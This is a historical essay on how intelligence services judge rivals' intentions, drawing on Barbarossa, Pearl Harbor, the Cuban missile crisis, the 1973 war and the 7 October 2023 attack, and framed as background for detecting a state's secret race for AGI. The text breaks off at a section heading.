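# Intelligence Estimates of Rivals' Intentions and the Detection of a Race for AGI

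## Capabilities, intentions and the stages of warning

Intelligence services watch rival states to learn what they can do and what their leaders intend to do. Intentions are usually harder to judge, and governments have misjudged them badly even when they had a great deal of accurate information. If a government secretly decided to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, its rivals would have to infer that decision from outside, using much the same institutions.

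The argument relies mainly on four cases. On 22 June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union in Operation Barbarossa, surprising Stalin despite many warnings. On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor. In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, weeks after US intelligence agencies had jointly judged such a deployment unlikely. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise, some Soviet officials feared that the United States was preparing a nuclear strike, and many American analysts were slow to believe the fear was real.

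### The basic terms

A capability is what a state can physically do with the forces, factories or computing power it has. An intention is what its leaders plan to do, or would do under given conditions. An intelligence estimate is a formal judgment, written for policymakers, about something its writers do not know for certain. The agreed judgments of the US intelligence agencies are called National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), or Special National Intelligence Estimates (SNIEs) when the question is urgent.

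Strategic surprise is a major move by an adversary that catches a state unprepared because its leaders did not expect it. Two kinds of warning can prevent or soften it. Strategic warning is notice that a rival is likely to make a hostile decision, or has already made one, early enough to change policy. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is imminent or under way. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning, thought official usage muddled the two, and in *Strategic Warning* she objected to a Pentagon definition that tied strategic warning to imminent hostilities. A state can have one kind of warning without the other. Japanese officers watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months in 1944 and 1945, and judged correctly that an attack would come and could come at any time after 1 August. They had no immediate notice of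 the attack when it came, around midnight on 8 August.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter also made the terms "signal" and "noise" standard. A signal is evidence that points to what the adversary will do, and noise is the mass of evidence that points elsewhere. Noise can still be accurate. According to Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, much of the noise before the attack pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and Japan did advance southward.

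The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) borrows signal detection theory from medicine as a way to score intelligence forecasts. In this theory, a false alarm is a warning of something that is not happening, and a miss is a failure to warn of something that is. With the same evidence, a service that warns more readily will have fewer misses and more false alarms.

### Why intentions are harder to observe

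Capabilities leave traces that a rival can observe. A bomber force, for example, needs airfields, factories and crews, and takes years to build. Sherman Kent, who ran the production of US national estimates from 1952 to 1967, used the Soviet Bison bomber as an example. American observers had photographed the aircraft, listened to it and timed it in flight, but Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, conceded that the CIA and the US Air Force still disagreed about how many were in service. Some official in Moscow knew the number, however, and better intelligence collection could bring the American figure closer to it.

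A rival's intentions may be known to only a few people. Grabo pointed out that the most visible preparations for an attack, the large movements of troops and supplies, often begin weeks or months ahead. Staff conferences, the issue of ammunition and the order itself are left for the final days, and none of these needs much visible activity. To detect them, an intelligence service needs an agent in the enemy's headquarters or, with luck, a defector.

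Leaders can also fake an intention to attack or disguise a real one. They can mass an army as a bluff, present preparations for a real attack as an exercise, or feed the other side's spies a false date for the attack.

Intentions can also change suddenly. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with a set date, of which about 44 per cent started late and 5 per cent early. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on western Europe 29 times before he launched it in May 1940. A source who truthfully reports each new date will soon seem unreliable. Sometimes there is no intention to discover, because the leaders have not decided what to do.

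Capabilities are not always easier to judge than intentions. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) found it a mystery that so many people thought capabilities could be measured but intentions could not be known. Analysts usually underestimated the size of armies that were mobilising. The Chinese force in Manchuria before the offensive of November 1950, for example, was probably at least double most estimates. In the Vietnam War, intentions were often clearer than capabilities. American analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to supply its units in the South through Laos, but they struggled to work out how much was getting through.

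Grabo also held that an extraordinary build-up of force is often the best single evidence of intent, since states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could tell from the build-up across the Channel alone that an invasion was coming. The argument is strong for massed armies, which are expensive to keep ready and have few other uses, but weaker for anything a state might build anyway.

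### Why states estimate them anyway

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should report what the enemy can do and not try to judge what he intends. This is sound advice for a commander in the field. Grabo blamed the near disaster that US and allied forces suffered in Korea in November 1950 on a breach of this rule: the campaign went ahead without regard to China's ability to intervene, on the assumption that China did not intend to.

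A government cannot follow the rule in every case, because it faces many states, each able to harm it in many ways, and it cannot prepare against all of them at once. Kent described the "worst case" estimate that results from trying. It lists everything the adversary could do and assumes that he may do all of it, even if that would damage his own larger aims. Such an estimate protects its author from a charge of complacency, but its readers either tire of the alarms and ignore the one that matters, or take fright and make a drastically wrong decision.

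Preparing for an attack can also make one more likely. Israeli leaders received warning before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, but they were reluctant to mobilise. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) recounts their fear that a call-up would damage the economy and might itself encourage the Egyptians and Syrians to prepare for war. They made the wrong choice, but the risks were real, and a government that ignored them would mobilise at every scare.

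An intelligence service also cannot really avoid judging intentions. Grabo noticed that analysts do it every day without writing it down. For years, nobody needs to state that China is not about to attack the offshore islands in the Taiwan Strait, because nothing suggests that it is. In her account, analysts are comfortable with such negative judgments, and tend to say that they cannot judge intentions only when one starts to look doubtful and they would have to replace it with a positive one.

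### From a report to a decision

Suppose an American attaché in a rival's capital in the 1950s sees a train carrying bridging equipment toward the frontier. His report has to pass through collection, evaluation, an agreed estimate and reception by the president before it can lead to action, and it can fail at any of these stages. Ikani sorts the possible failures into analytical failures, process failures (the warning is not passed on) and political failures. Political failures can usefully be divided further into failures of reception, in which a leader disbelieves the warning, and failures of response, in which the leader believes it but does nothing.

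An attaché can report signs of an attack only if one is already posted to the country. When North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, the United States had been collecting too little information on North Korea, and the attack came as a surprise. Grabo traced this failure of collection to an earlier failure of analysis: officials had not assigned more effort to the country because they did not believe it would attack.

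His report then reaches a desk officer, who decides what it is worth. Kent thought that the choice of officer could matter a good deal, because the first readers' judgment can discredit a true report or give currency to a false one. The people who write estimates see only what survives this sorting. In Kent's day the staff who handled the daily flow put out some ten thousand items a year, compared with 50 to 80 estimates. Grabo wrote that the material an analyst ought to deal with can grow tenfold in a crisis. Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the US agencies had plenty of reliable information, but several important pieces apparently never reached even their own senior officials. Before Pearl Harbor, security rules also kept some of the evidence from the people who could have used it.

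If the report survives, it becomes one item among the thousands that lie behind a national estimate. A full-dress NIE, Kent wrote, went down an assembly line of "eight or more stations". In a longer account, Kent (1994), in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, took the procedure step by step:

- The agencies agreed on a schedule of estimates.
- The Office of National Estimates, a unit of the CIA, wrote terms of reference, which set out the questions.
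- The State Department, the armed services and other agencies sent in contributions.
- A regional staff in the Office wrote a draft.
- The Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior officials and former academics under Kent's chairmanship, reworked the draft.
- Representatives of all the agencies argued through it paragraph by paragraph.
- The Board briefed the Director of Central Intelligence on whatever the representatives could not settle.
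- The heads of the agencies met to approve the paper, with any dissents in footnotes.

An intelligence estimate normally took six to eight weeks to produce, and the big papers on Soviet forces took six to eight months. In an emergency the agencies could produce an estimate in an evening, as they did during the Suez crisis of November 1956.

Kent thought the labour worthwhile because informed colleagues tended to reject far-fetched claims, and the right to dissent meant that the main text did not have to please everybody. His account also shows how analysis can fail at this stage. In 1951 the Board agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility", but when Kent and a colleague asked the members what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against. Kent also thought some dissents were motivated by that year's budget requests.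 When the US Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any comment that the Soviets had little enthusiasm for such a project.

Grabo had less faith in consensus. In her experience, the most accurate judgments in a crisis often came from a minority within each agency. Even the footnotes left these judgments out, because they recorded the views of whole agencies. It is hard to know how far to trust this, since she gives no count and people remember a minority that was right about an attack better than one that predicted an attack that never came. Her explanation, that each person who joins the process dilutes the judgment a little for the sake of agreement, is still believable.

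A finished estimate was also hard to reopen. Kent's Board would redo one only if it had firm evidence of a significant departure from what it had written. One trainload of bridging equipment was unlikely to meet that standard, and the attaché's report would have gone out with that day's current intelligence items.

Then the president has to read the warning and believe it. Grabo treated it as an axiom that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. If analysts write that the adversary can attack if he chooses to, a busy reader may be reassured, thinking the adversary is still undecided, when the analysts believe he has probably decided to attack.

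The months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 come close to an experiment on how governments receive warnings. US intelligence described the coming invasion in detail. The Biden administration accepted the warning, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded. Ikani attributes much of the disbelief to the Americans' record, since they had been wrong about Iraq two decades earlier and the fall of Kabul had surprised them months before.

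The political scientist Richard Betts wrote in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) that "failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end". *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article in a US Army War College publication, cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett that supports this view. They found that US intelligence had produced unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents who were pursuing other policies did not widely recognise it. In the Korean case, according to Grabo, some analysts did forecast the North Korean attack of June 1950, but their agencies' official publications did not, so whether the failure was one of reception or of analysis depends on which of the two one counts as the warning.

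Even a warning that leaders accept does no good until somebody acts on it. US and allied troops first met Chinese forces in Korea in late October 1950. On 15 November the interagency committee responsible for warning reached a judgment that, in Grabo's view, gave substantial notice of a major intervention. The Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Nobody can establish who read the judgment or believed it, but in those eleven days no one ordered a halt to the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared a defence. In May 1940 the Dutch did not alert their forces, though the Belgians did, even after a week's notice of the German attack from Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence. Oster had also told the Dutch of nearly every earlier date that Hitler set.

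The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about this kind of paralysis in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He counted procrastination, internal disagreement and waiting for a certainty that usually comes too late among the ingredients of surprise. Jack Davis, who had worked with the CIA since 1956, argued that the whole government, not just its intelligence services, should therefore be responsible for strategic warning.

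Success at this point is hard to recognise. If the president believes the warning and reinforces the frontier, and the rival then calls off the attack, the episode looks like a false alarm. Ikani repeats an older observation that most successful warnings look like false alarms. The attaché may have been right about the train and still gain a reputation for raising false alarms, which the desk officer will remember when the attaché's next report arrives.

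## How a fixed theory of the enemy absorbs contrary evidence

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Stalin had been receiving warnings for about six months. Hitler had ordered preparations for the war in June and July 1940 and signed the plan for Barbarossa on 18 December. His intention was settled, and Soviet agents discovered a good deal of it. Stalin interpreted their reports according to his theory of what Hitler wanted, and he held on to that theory until the invasion began.

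### What reached Stalin

At least five Soviet organisations gathered intelligence abroad: the army, the navy, the state security police, the foreign ministry and the Comintern, the international league of communist parties. The military attaché in Berlin sent the first important report on 29 December 1940, eleven days after Hitler signed the plan. He wrote that Hitler had ordered preparations for war and would declare it in March 1941. When Moscow asked for details, he replied on 4 January that his source was relying on a secret order from Hitler but had not seen the order.

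By 28 February, the Soviet agent Rudolf von Scheliha had supplied a provisional date of 20 May for the German invasion, according to a History News Network review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*. Sources in Bucharest, Budapest, Sofia and Rome supported his report, as did Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo. On 17 April an informant in Prague correctly predicted an invasion in the second half of June. His source was a senior German officer who worked under cover at the Škoda plants and whom Soviet intelligence already trusted. According to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, Stalin returned the report with a note in red pencil: "English provocation. Sort it out!" The military history site Weapons and Warfare quotes a personal warning that Churchill sent Stalin through the British ambassador the same month.

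The reports became more precise in June. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the security police, met Stalin on the 17th. He recalled that a sense of alarm never left him after that meeting, in a memoir published in English as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015). Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin, in an extract on Weapons and Warfare, describes the last two days before the invasion. On 20 June the head of the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were about to leave without finishing loading or unloading. On the evening of the 21st a Soviet spy in the German embassy in Moscow reported that the staff had been ordered to move into the building and expected war that night. The Soviet ambassador in Berlin finally wrote that an invasion was imminent. A German soldier crossed the border and told the Red Army that the attack would start within hours.

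Historians have counted the warnings in different ways. Donald Steury (2006), in a review of *What Stalin Knew*, cites one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, listed 84, according to Robert Stine's (1974) review of his book *Codeword Barbarossa*. The Russian historian Arsen Martirosyan told a newspaper, as the History News Network reported, that Soviet intelligence had named the date exactly or almost exactly 47 times in the last ten days before the invasion.

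None of these totals includes the reports that pointed the other way, so they are less informative than they look. The Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov, in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* ("Stalin's Missed Chance"), complains that editors have mostly published the documents that later events confirmed. Steury accepts Murphy's general case but doubts some of the items in it, such as German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's visit to two battleships at Gotenhafen in May 1941, which may have had nothing to do with an attack.

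### How military intelligence framed the reports

In July 1940 Filipp Golikov replaced Ivan Proskurov as head of Soviet military intelligence. Proskurov, an air force officer, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. He lost the job partly because of a quarrel with Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, but the Polish historian Piotr Kołakowski (2004) thought his main mistake was to disregard what Stalin wanted to hear. The regime shot Proskurov in October 1941. Golikov prospered and, by Steury's account, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's expectations.

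The best-known example is Golikov's summary of 20 March 1941. He set out much of the evidence of German preparations, including possible plans of attack. But he concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and that documents predicting war that spring were disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence.

Meltyukhov judges Golikov less harshly. He argues that the material was contradictory, and that some of it, such as reports of talks between Britain and Germany, seemed to support Golikov's conclusion. An honest officer could have made the same mistake, and the attaché's reports from Berlin contained it too. Their source expected Germany to defeat Britain first, in the spring, but Hitler planned to defeat the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain was over.

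By June Golikov was also badly underestimating the German force in the east. By his count, 120 to 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain. This nearly even split fit the idea that Hitler was still busy in the west. According to Kotkin, about 200 divisions stood on the Soviet frontier, 154 of them German.

Fear distorted the reporting well beyond Golikov's office, and some of what reached Stalin as independent confirmation only repeated his own opinion. The Soviet ambassador in London had received British intelligence about German troop concentrations, yet on 21 June he assured Moscow that he still thought an attack unlikely. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, later recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might be taken straight off "to have coffee with Beria", the head of the security police.

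### What Stalin believed instead

Stalin expected a war with Hitler sooner or later, and by June 1941 he had massed about 170 divisions, perhaps 2.7 million men, in the western Soviet Union. He doubted that war would come that year, and the facts behind his doubts were mostly true. Germany had lost the First World War while fighting on two fronts, so he assumed that Hitler would finish with Britain first. Germany was short of raw materials and was buying them from the Soviet Union under the pact of 1939, so an invasion would put its own supplies at risk. Britain stood to gain a great deal from a German-Soviet war, so he distrusted British warnings. *Just like that*, Sheila Fitzpatrick's (2018) review of Kotkin's book, stresses that Stalin took Hitler for a calculating statesman like himself and was slow to see how much Nazi ideology mattered.

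He still had to explain the German army on his border, and he settled on blackmail. Hitler had sent the troops to frighten him, on this theory, and would present demands, perhaps for Ukraine, before he attacked. Stalin had treated Finland in the same way in 1939, when he made demands and negotiated before he invaded, so there was probably some mirror imaging in his reasoning. Kotkin's account shows how he dealt with each kind of evidence:

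| Evidence | Stalin's explanation |
|---|---|
| The German build-up on the border | Hitler was applying pressure before he made his demands |
| Warnings from Churchill and headlines in the world's press | Britain and others wanted to start a German-Soviet war |
| The Berlin ambassador's report of an imminent invasion | British agents had fed the ambassador disinformation |
| A German deserter's warning | German generals had sent him to provoke a conflict |
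| Clashes at the frontier | German officers who wanted war were trying to force Hitler's hand |
| The absence of any German demands | The demands were still to come |

Given Grabo's point about extraordinary build-ups, the army on the border should have been the hardest evidence for Stalin to explain away. But Hitler would also have needed a credible threat to extort concessions. Evidence should change the odds between two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the other. If Hitler would have sent about 150 divisions to the border whether he planned to extort concessions or to invade, Stalin could not have learned which he intended by counting them correctly.

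British officials also expected the ultimatum, and many still did after British codebreakers had decrypted German war orders. They had no reason to fear Beria and had better evidence than Stalin on this point, so the theory must have been fairly persuasive on its merits.

### Deception or noise

German officials worked hard to sustain the theory. They first leaked a story that the troops in the east were training to invade Britain. Kotkin described two later stories in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2018). One was that the troops in south-eastern Europe were on their way to attack the British in the Middle East, and the other was that Hitler was preparing to blackmail Stalin. Goebbels's staff spread a rumour that Hitler would soon demand a 99-year lease on Ukraine, and Göring told indiscreet British contacts that he had drawn up the list of demands himself.

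Murphy's book also contains two letters in which Hitler told Stalin that he had moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to hide his preparations against Britain. He promised, on his honour as head of state, not to attack. Murphy found the letters in published Russian collections. Steury thinks some historians may question whether the letters are genuine, but he would not dismiss the letters himself.

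Whaley built his explanation of the surprise on this campaign. Wohlstetter had explained Pearl Harbor largely by noise, which made the true signals hard to pick out. Whaley thought Stalin's problem was closer to the reverse, because the Germans had given Stalin a coherent explanation for what they could not hide, and it made him confident of a wrong answer. *Military Deception*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of US Army doctrine, draws a similar distinction between making an opponent so uncertain that he delays and making him certain enough to take a mistaken decision.

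The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. More reports and better sorting should help a leader who cannot separate signals from noise, but they may do nothing for one who holds a convincing but false theory of the enemy, since he will use it to interpret the new reports too.

Whaley also studied 168 battles in 17 wars between 1914 and 1968. According to the introduction to Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, a CIA journal article, he found that deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82 per cent of the strategic surprises, and he could credit passive secrecy in only 4 of 61 cases. The figures suggest that attackers who achieve surprise have usually done more than keep their plans secret. They are weaker evidence for his reading of Stalin, because calling deception a "significant factor" depends heavily on the historian's judgment, and because deception can contribute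 to surprise by confusing the victim as well as by convincing him.

Each explanation seems right about a different part of what Stalin believed. He was uncertain about timing. On the afternoon of 21 June he told the commander of the Moscow military district that the situation was "unsettled" and ordered the city's anti-aircraft defences to 75 per cent readiness. The Germans had also mixed obvious falsehoods into his intelligence, and Kotkin thinks he could not tell which parts to trust. These falsehoods acted as noise, even though they were deliberate. Stalin was much more confident that Germany would make demands before attacking, and this belief did the most damage because it led him to expect notice. Whaley's account fits this belief well, but German deception does not explain why Stalin was so receptive. He already assumed that Hitler would avoid a second front, and the Germans mostly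 told him things he was inclined to believe.

### The case for Stalin

Stalin had heard predictions of a German attack for at least fourteen specific dates between March and mid-June 1941, and each had passed without one. Some of the sources may have been truthful, since Hitler's plan called for preparations to be complete by 15 May. The season for starting an invasion was also running out, so if nothing happened in the next few weeks, Stalin could expect to be safe for another year.

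Mobilising might have brought on the war Stalin was trying to avoid. He regarded a general mobilisation as almost the same as war, and thought Hitler could use nearly any Soviet move as a justification. The Red Army badly needed another year. Only about 1,800 of its roughly 25,000 tanks were the newer T-34 and KV types, and about a quarter of its warplanes were up to date.

Some historians also dispute that the intelligence was clear. Meltyukhov concludes that Soviet agents never obtained unambiguous evidence of German intentions for the summer of 1941. He thinks that even Sorge, who got his information from the German embassy in Tokyo, unknowingly passed on German disinformation. Meltyukhov is controversial because he also argues that Moscow was planning to attack Germany that summer. In *Советские планы ответа на военные приготовления Германии* (2025) ("Soviet plans for responding to Germany's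 military preparations"), Vadim Myakota and Sergei Kudryashov studied the Soviet general staff's papers and found working drafts but no plan for such an attack. However, others share Meltyukhov's criticism of the intelligence, which does not depend on his claim about a Soviet attack. *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941* (Czak 2014) found that the overall picture was muddled and easy to discount until about the beginning of June. After that the reports agreed, but by then it was probably too late for the Soviet Union to react without the Germans noticing.

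Czak's argument is strong on full mobilisation but less convincing on smaller precautions. The Germans caught thousands of Soviet aircraft on the ground, and only the German army had occupied its firing positions on the frontier. Commanders can disperse aircraft and man positions in days, but Stalin would not let them take up combat positions, and he agreed to raise the troops' readiness only on the last night, with strict orders to avoid provocation. Steury holds that Stalin's intelligence services served him well and that he alone was to blame for ignoring them. That seems too harsh on Stalin about the spring and too generous to Golikov throughout, but it is hard to dispute for the last week or so.

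### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Stalin's rule by terror may not explain the whole failure. The Israeli cases are a useful check because Israeli officers could disagree with their superiors without risking their lives.

Before October 1973, Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory that Israelis still call "the concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and hold back the Israeli air force, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This was a reasonable account of Egyptian thinking for some time. But in the autumn of 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without those weapons, and the analysts did not revise their theory.

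The Israeli analysts had an explanation for each sign of war that followed. They attributed the troops along the Suez Canal to a military exercise Egypt had announced. Syria had lost a dozen aircraft in a battle with the Israeli air force in September, so they read its build-up as nervousness. Israel had also raised its readiness that spring after earlier warnings, and when no attack came, the sceptics in military intelligence gained credibility. On 5 October, the day before the war, the analysts described the Egyptian preparations in detail and still judged an attack unlikely. Golikov's summary had likewise set out the evidence for an attack and then concluded against it.

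Israel then spent decades studying the failure. In *50 years and one day*, Michael Milshtein (2026) argues that many of the same patterns returned before 7 October 2023, including groupthink, contempt for the enemy and more faith in technology than in cultural understanding. On that day, attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages.

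The Israeli military published its main inquiries in February 2025. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army report reveals years of misreading Hamas*, investigators found that officers thought Hamas in Gaza was not a major threat, did not want a large war, and had lost much of its tunnel network. Officers also believed that the high-tech border barrier would stop any attack and that eleven days of fighting in May 2021 had deterred Hamas.

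The most important contrary evidence was Hamas's own plan of attack. Its leaders began discussing a large assault after the 2014 war, according to DW, and Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after he took charge in Gaza in 2017. Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, heard of a battle plan as early as 2018 but did not think it realistic, according to its own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). Military intelligence obtained the plan known as "Jericho Wall" in 2022, and JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that it also dismissed the plan as unrealistic.

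Officers' beliefs about Hamas's capability and intentions reinforced each other. Officers who were sure that Hamas could not break through the barrier could treat the plan as a fantasy and had less reason to ask whether Hamas was deterred, while those who were sure it was deterred had less reason to check whether the barrier would hold.

Israeli military investigators found that Hamas had systematically used deception to reinforce what Israel already believed, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Hamas revived protests at the border in the month before the attack, and the last 24 hours were completely quiet. Israeli intelligence did not flag the quiet as suspicious, ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reported.

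The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organisation, notes that junior analysts and border sentries correctly reported several times that Hamas was preparing a large attack, but their superiors ignored them. IDA blames political and military leaders for refusing to see the connections. The military's own investigators put more of the blame on the intelligence directorate for not helping decision-makers see that their approach was wrong.

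A fixed theory does not explain everything that went wrong in 2023. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the chief of staff knew nothing about Jericho Wall. He could not have disbelieved a plan he had never heard of, so in his case the process had failed. Collection also failed. Hamas considered carrying out the attack in May 2021, and military intelligence did not know of the plan at the time. JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that a later expert committee concluded military intelligence had also failed to track Hamas's growing capabilities and to detect its final preparations.

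All of this is provisional. The military was investigating itself, and *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7*, a ynetnews analysis, accused the intelligence directorate of remaining stuck in the mindset that had caused the failure. *October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a team under Roni Numa, a reserve general, was still working on why the security services had missed Hamas's plans for years. Israel had still not set up a state commission of inquiry that October (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

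### What would have disproved each theory

Stalin could have checked his theory that Germany was massing its army to extort concessions, because a government that wants concessions should want to hear an offer. In June 1941 Molotov, the foreign minister, asked to visit Berlin, and Goebbels noted in his diary on the 18th that the Germans had fobbed him off. On the 21st the Soviet ambassador had urgent orders to see the German foreign minister, Ribbentrop, who had deliberately left the capital. A Soviet duty officer telephoned the German foreign ministry every thirty minutes that evening without success. Avoiding these talks fit a planned invasion much better than an attempt at extortion. But Stalin had set no date by which the German demands had to arrive, so he could keep waiting for them.

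In 1973 Israeli analysts were watching for Egypt to acquire long-range aircraft and missiles. Those weapons mattered only as a way to counter the Israeli air force, and anti-aircraft missiles near the canal could also protect an Egyptian army that meant to advance only a few miles. Good evidence that Egypt was planning a short advance under that cover would have disproved the concept, even if Egypt had acquired no new bombers.

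The belief that Hamas could not cross the barrier was the easiest to test, because testing it did not require knowing what Hamas's leaders intended. Once Israeli officers had the Jericho Wall plan, they could have tried it against their own defences in an exercise. The belief that Hamas was deterred was harder to test, because one would expect a quiet border whether the enemy was deterred or was hiding an imminent attack. Rehearsals of the specific steps in the plan would have been much better evidence, and the junior analysts and sentries who warned of a large attack were best placed to see them.

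## Why Washington did not expect Japan to attack a stronger power

In the summer of 1941, when American officials were deciding how hard to press Japan, many of them underestimated the chance that it would go to war with the United States. They had largely corrected themselves by late November, but hardly anyone in government expected Japan to begin by striking the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii. Better intelligence collection might have exposed the plan to attack the fleet. The earlier misjudgment had more to do with how Americans thought Japan's leaders would weigh a war they were likely to lose.

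### What officials knew by late November

US codebreakers had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic cipher, which they called Purple, since 1940. On 5 November 1941 they translated an order from Tokyo to the Japanese embassy in Washington to have any agreement ready for signature by the 25th. According to Persico's *Catastrophe or Conspiracy*, even the Japanese negotiators did not know the reason for the deadline: their government had decided to go to war if the talks failed.

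Army intelligence (G-2) was following Japan's troops. In August, its *Developments in the Far Eastern Situation* (1941) correctly listed southward expansion among Japan's aims. On 25 November, G-2's *Far Eastern Situation* (1941) included reports of troopships leaving the Shanghai area with landing boats aboard. Two days later, *Recent developments in the Far East* (1941) gave a count of 24,000 soldiers and 184 boats.

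By late November 1941, some of the most senior officials expected war within days. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary for 25 November that Roosevelt thought a Japanese attack was likely, perhaps on the following Monday, according to Prologue Magazine. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, told the British ambassador on 29 November that Japan might strike suddenly over a wide area, as he recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State Regarding a Conversation* (1941).

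On 27 November the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that it expected an aggressive Japanese move within days, probably a landing in the Philippines or on the Thai or Kra peninsula (the neck of land that leads down to Malaya), or possibly in Borneo. Stobie (2007), in *More to the Story*, compared this list with what happened. Japan attacked the Philippines, Thailand and Malaya on the first day of the war and Borneo about a week later. The fighting in Malaya began nearly two hours before the raid on Pearl Harbor.

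Stobie, a US naval officer, concludes that American intelligence understood Japan's plans far better than its reputation suggests. That seems right about the direction of the Japanese advance but a little generous about the rest. The navy had listed possible targets as alternatives, and Japan attacked nearly all of them at once, along with Hong Kong, Guam, Wake, Midway and Hawaii. An earlier warning, on 24 November, had named Guam, but it also included a surprise move "in any direction", so no attack could have proved it wrong.

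Army analysts were further from the truth. G-2's *Brief Periodic Estimate of the Situation, December 1, 1941‑March 31, 1942* (1941), dated 29 November, eight days before the war began, listed nine courses open to Japan, including an attack on the Philippines but not one on Hawaii. The analysts judged the occupation of Thailand the most probable. They thought Japan had too many objectives to concentrate on any one of them and be sure of success, and that its opponents had at least four months to strengthen their positions.

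### The decision in Tokyo

A small group of ministers and military chiefs made Japan's decisions in liaison conferences and took the important ones to an imperial conference for the emperor's approval. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) traces these decisions through the year. On 2 July an imperial conference approved the occupation of southern French Indochina, a step towards the oil, tin and rubber of south-east Asia. The leaders agreed that the risk of war with Britain and the United States would not deter them. They had therefore accepted that risk before the American oil embargo, which is often given as the cause of the war.

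Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. He thought a complete oil cut-off would drive Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies, so he meant to keep some oil flowing and use the licences to tighten the supply now and then. But Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, and other officials who favoured a harder line refused every Japanese request. When Roosevelt discovered in August that the oil had stopped, he let the embargo stand, for reasons that remain unclear. Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, at least three quarters of it from the United States.

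The embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline. On 6 September the head of the planning board told an imperial conference that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even if civilian use was strictly rationed. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, later said that military fuel would last two years at most. The navy also expected to fall further behind the US Navy, because Congress had voted for an enormous building programme. In late 1941 Japan had about 70 per cent of the tonnage of the whole US Navy, and it expected to have 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

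Japan's leaders could have ended the embargo by accepting the American terms, which required Japan to withdraw its troops from Indochina and China and leave its alliance with Germany and Italy. But they feared that Washington would demand Manchuria next, and perhaps Korea.

Japan's leaders did not expect to conquer the United States. In a paper for the September conference, the military leaders predicted a long war of endurance and thought an American surrender nearly impossible. They hoped instead that Japanese victories in south-east Asia, or the fall of Britain, would turn American opinion against the war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and pressed for the Pearl Harbor attack, predicted that autumn that Japan would exhaust its resources over several years. He wrote: "We must not start a war with so little chance of success." Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's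 chief of staff, said it was natural not to know what would happen in five years.

At an imperial conference on 5 November, Japan's leaders decided to go to war in early December unless diplomacy succeeded first, and the emperor approved the war plans. They confirmed the decision at a final conference on 1 December.

According to the telegrams in *Japanese-American relations (7-24-41 – 11-30-41)*, the State Department drafted a three-month truce under which Japan would leave southern Indochina and the United States would allow it limited imports, including a small amount of oil for civilians. Chinese officials objected strongly. The department dropped the draft after consulting its allies and did not mention it to the Japanese, whose leaders never learned of it. The offer might not have been enough, since the civilian oil would not have refuelled the fleet, but it would have tested whether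 Tokyo wanted time.

### Why leaders might choose a war they expect to lose

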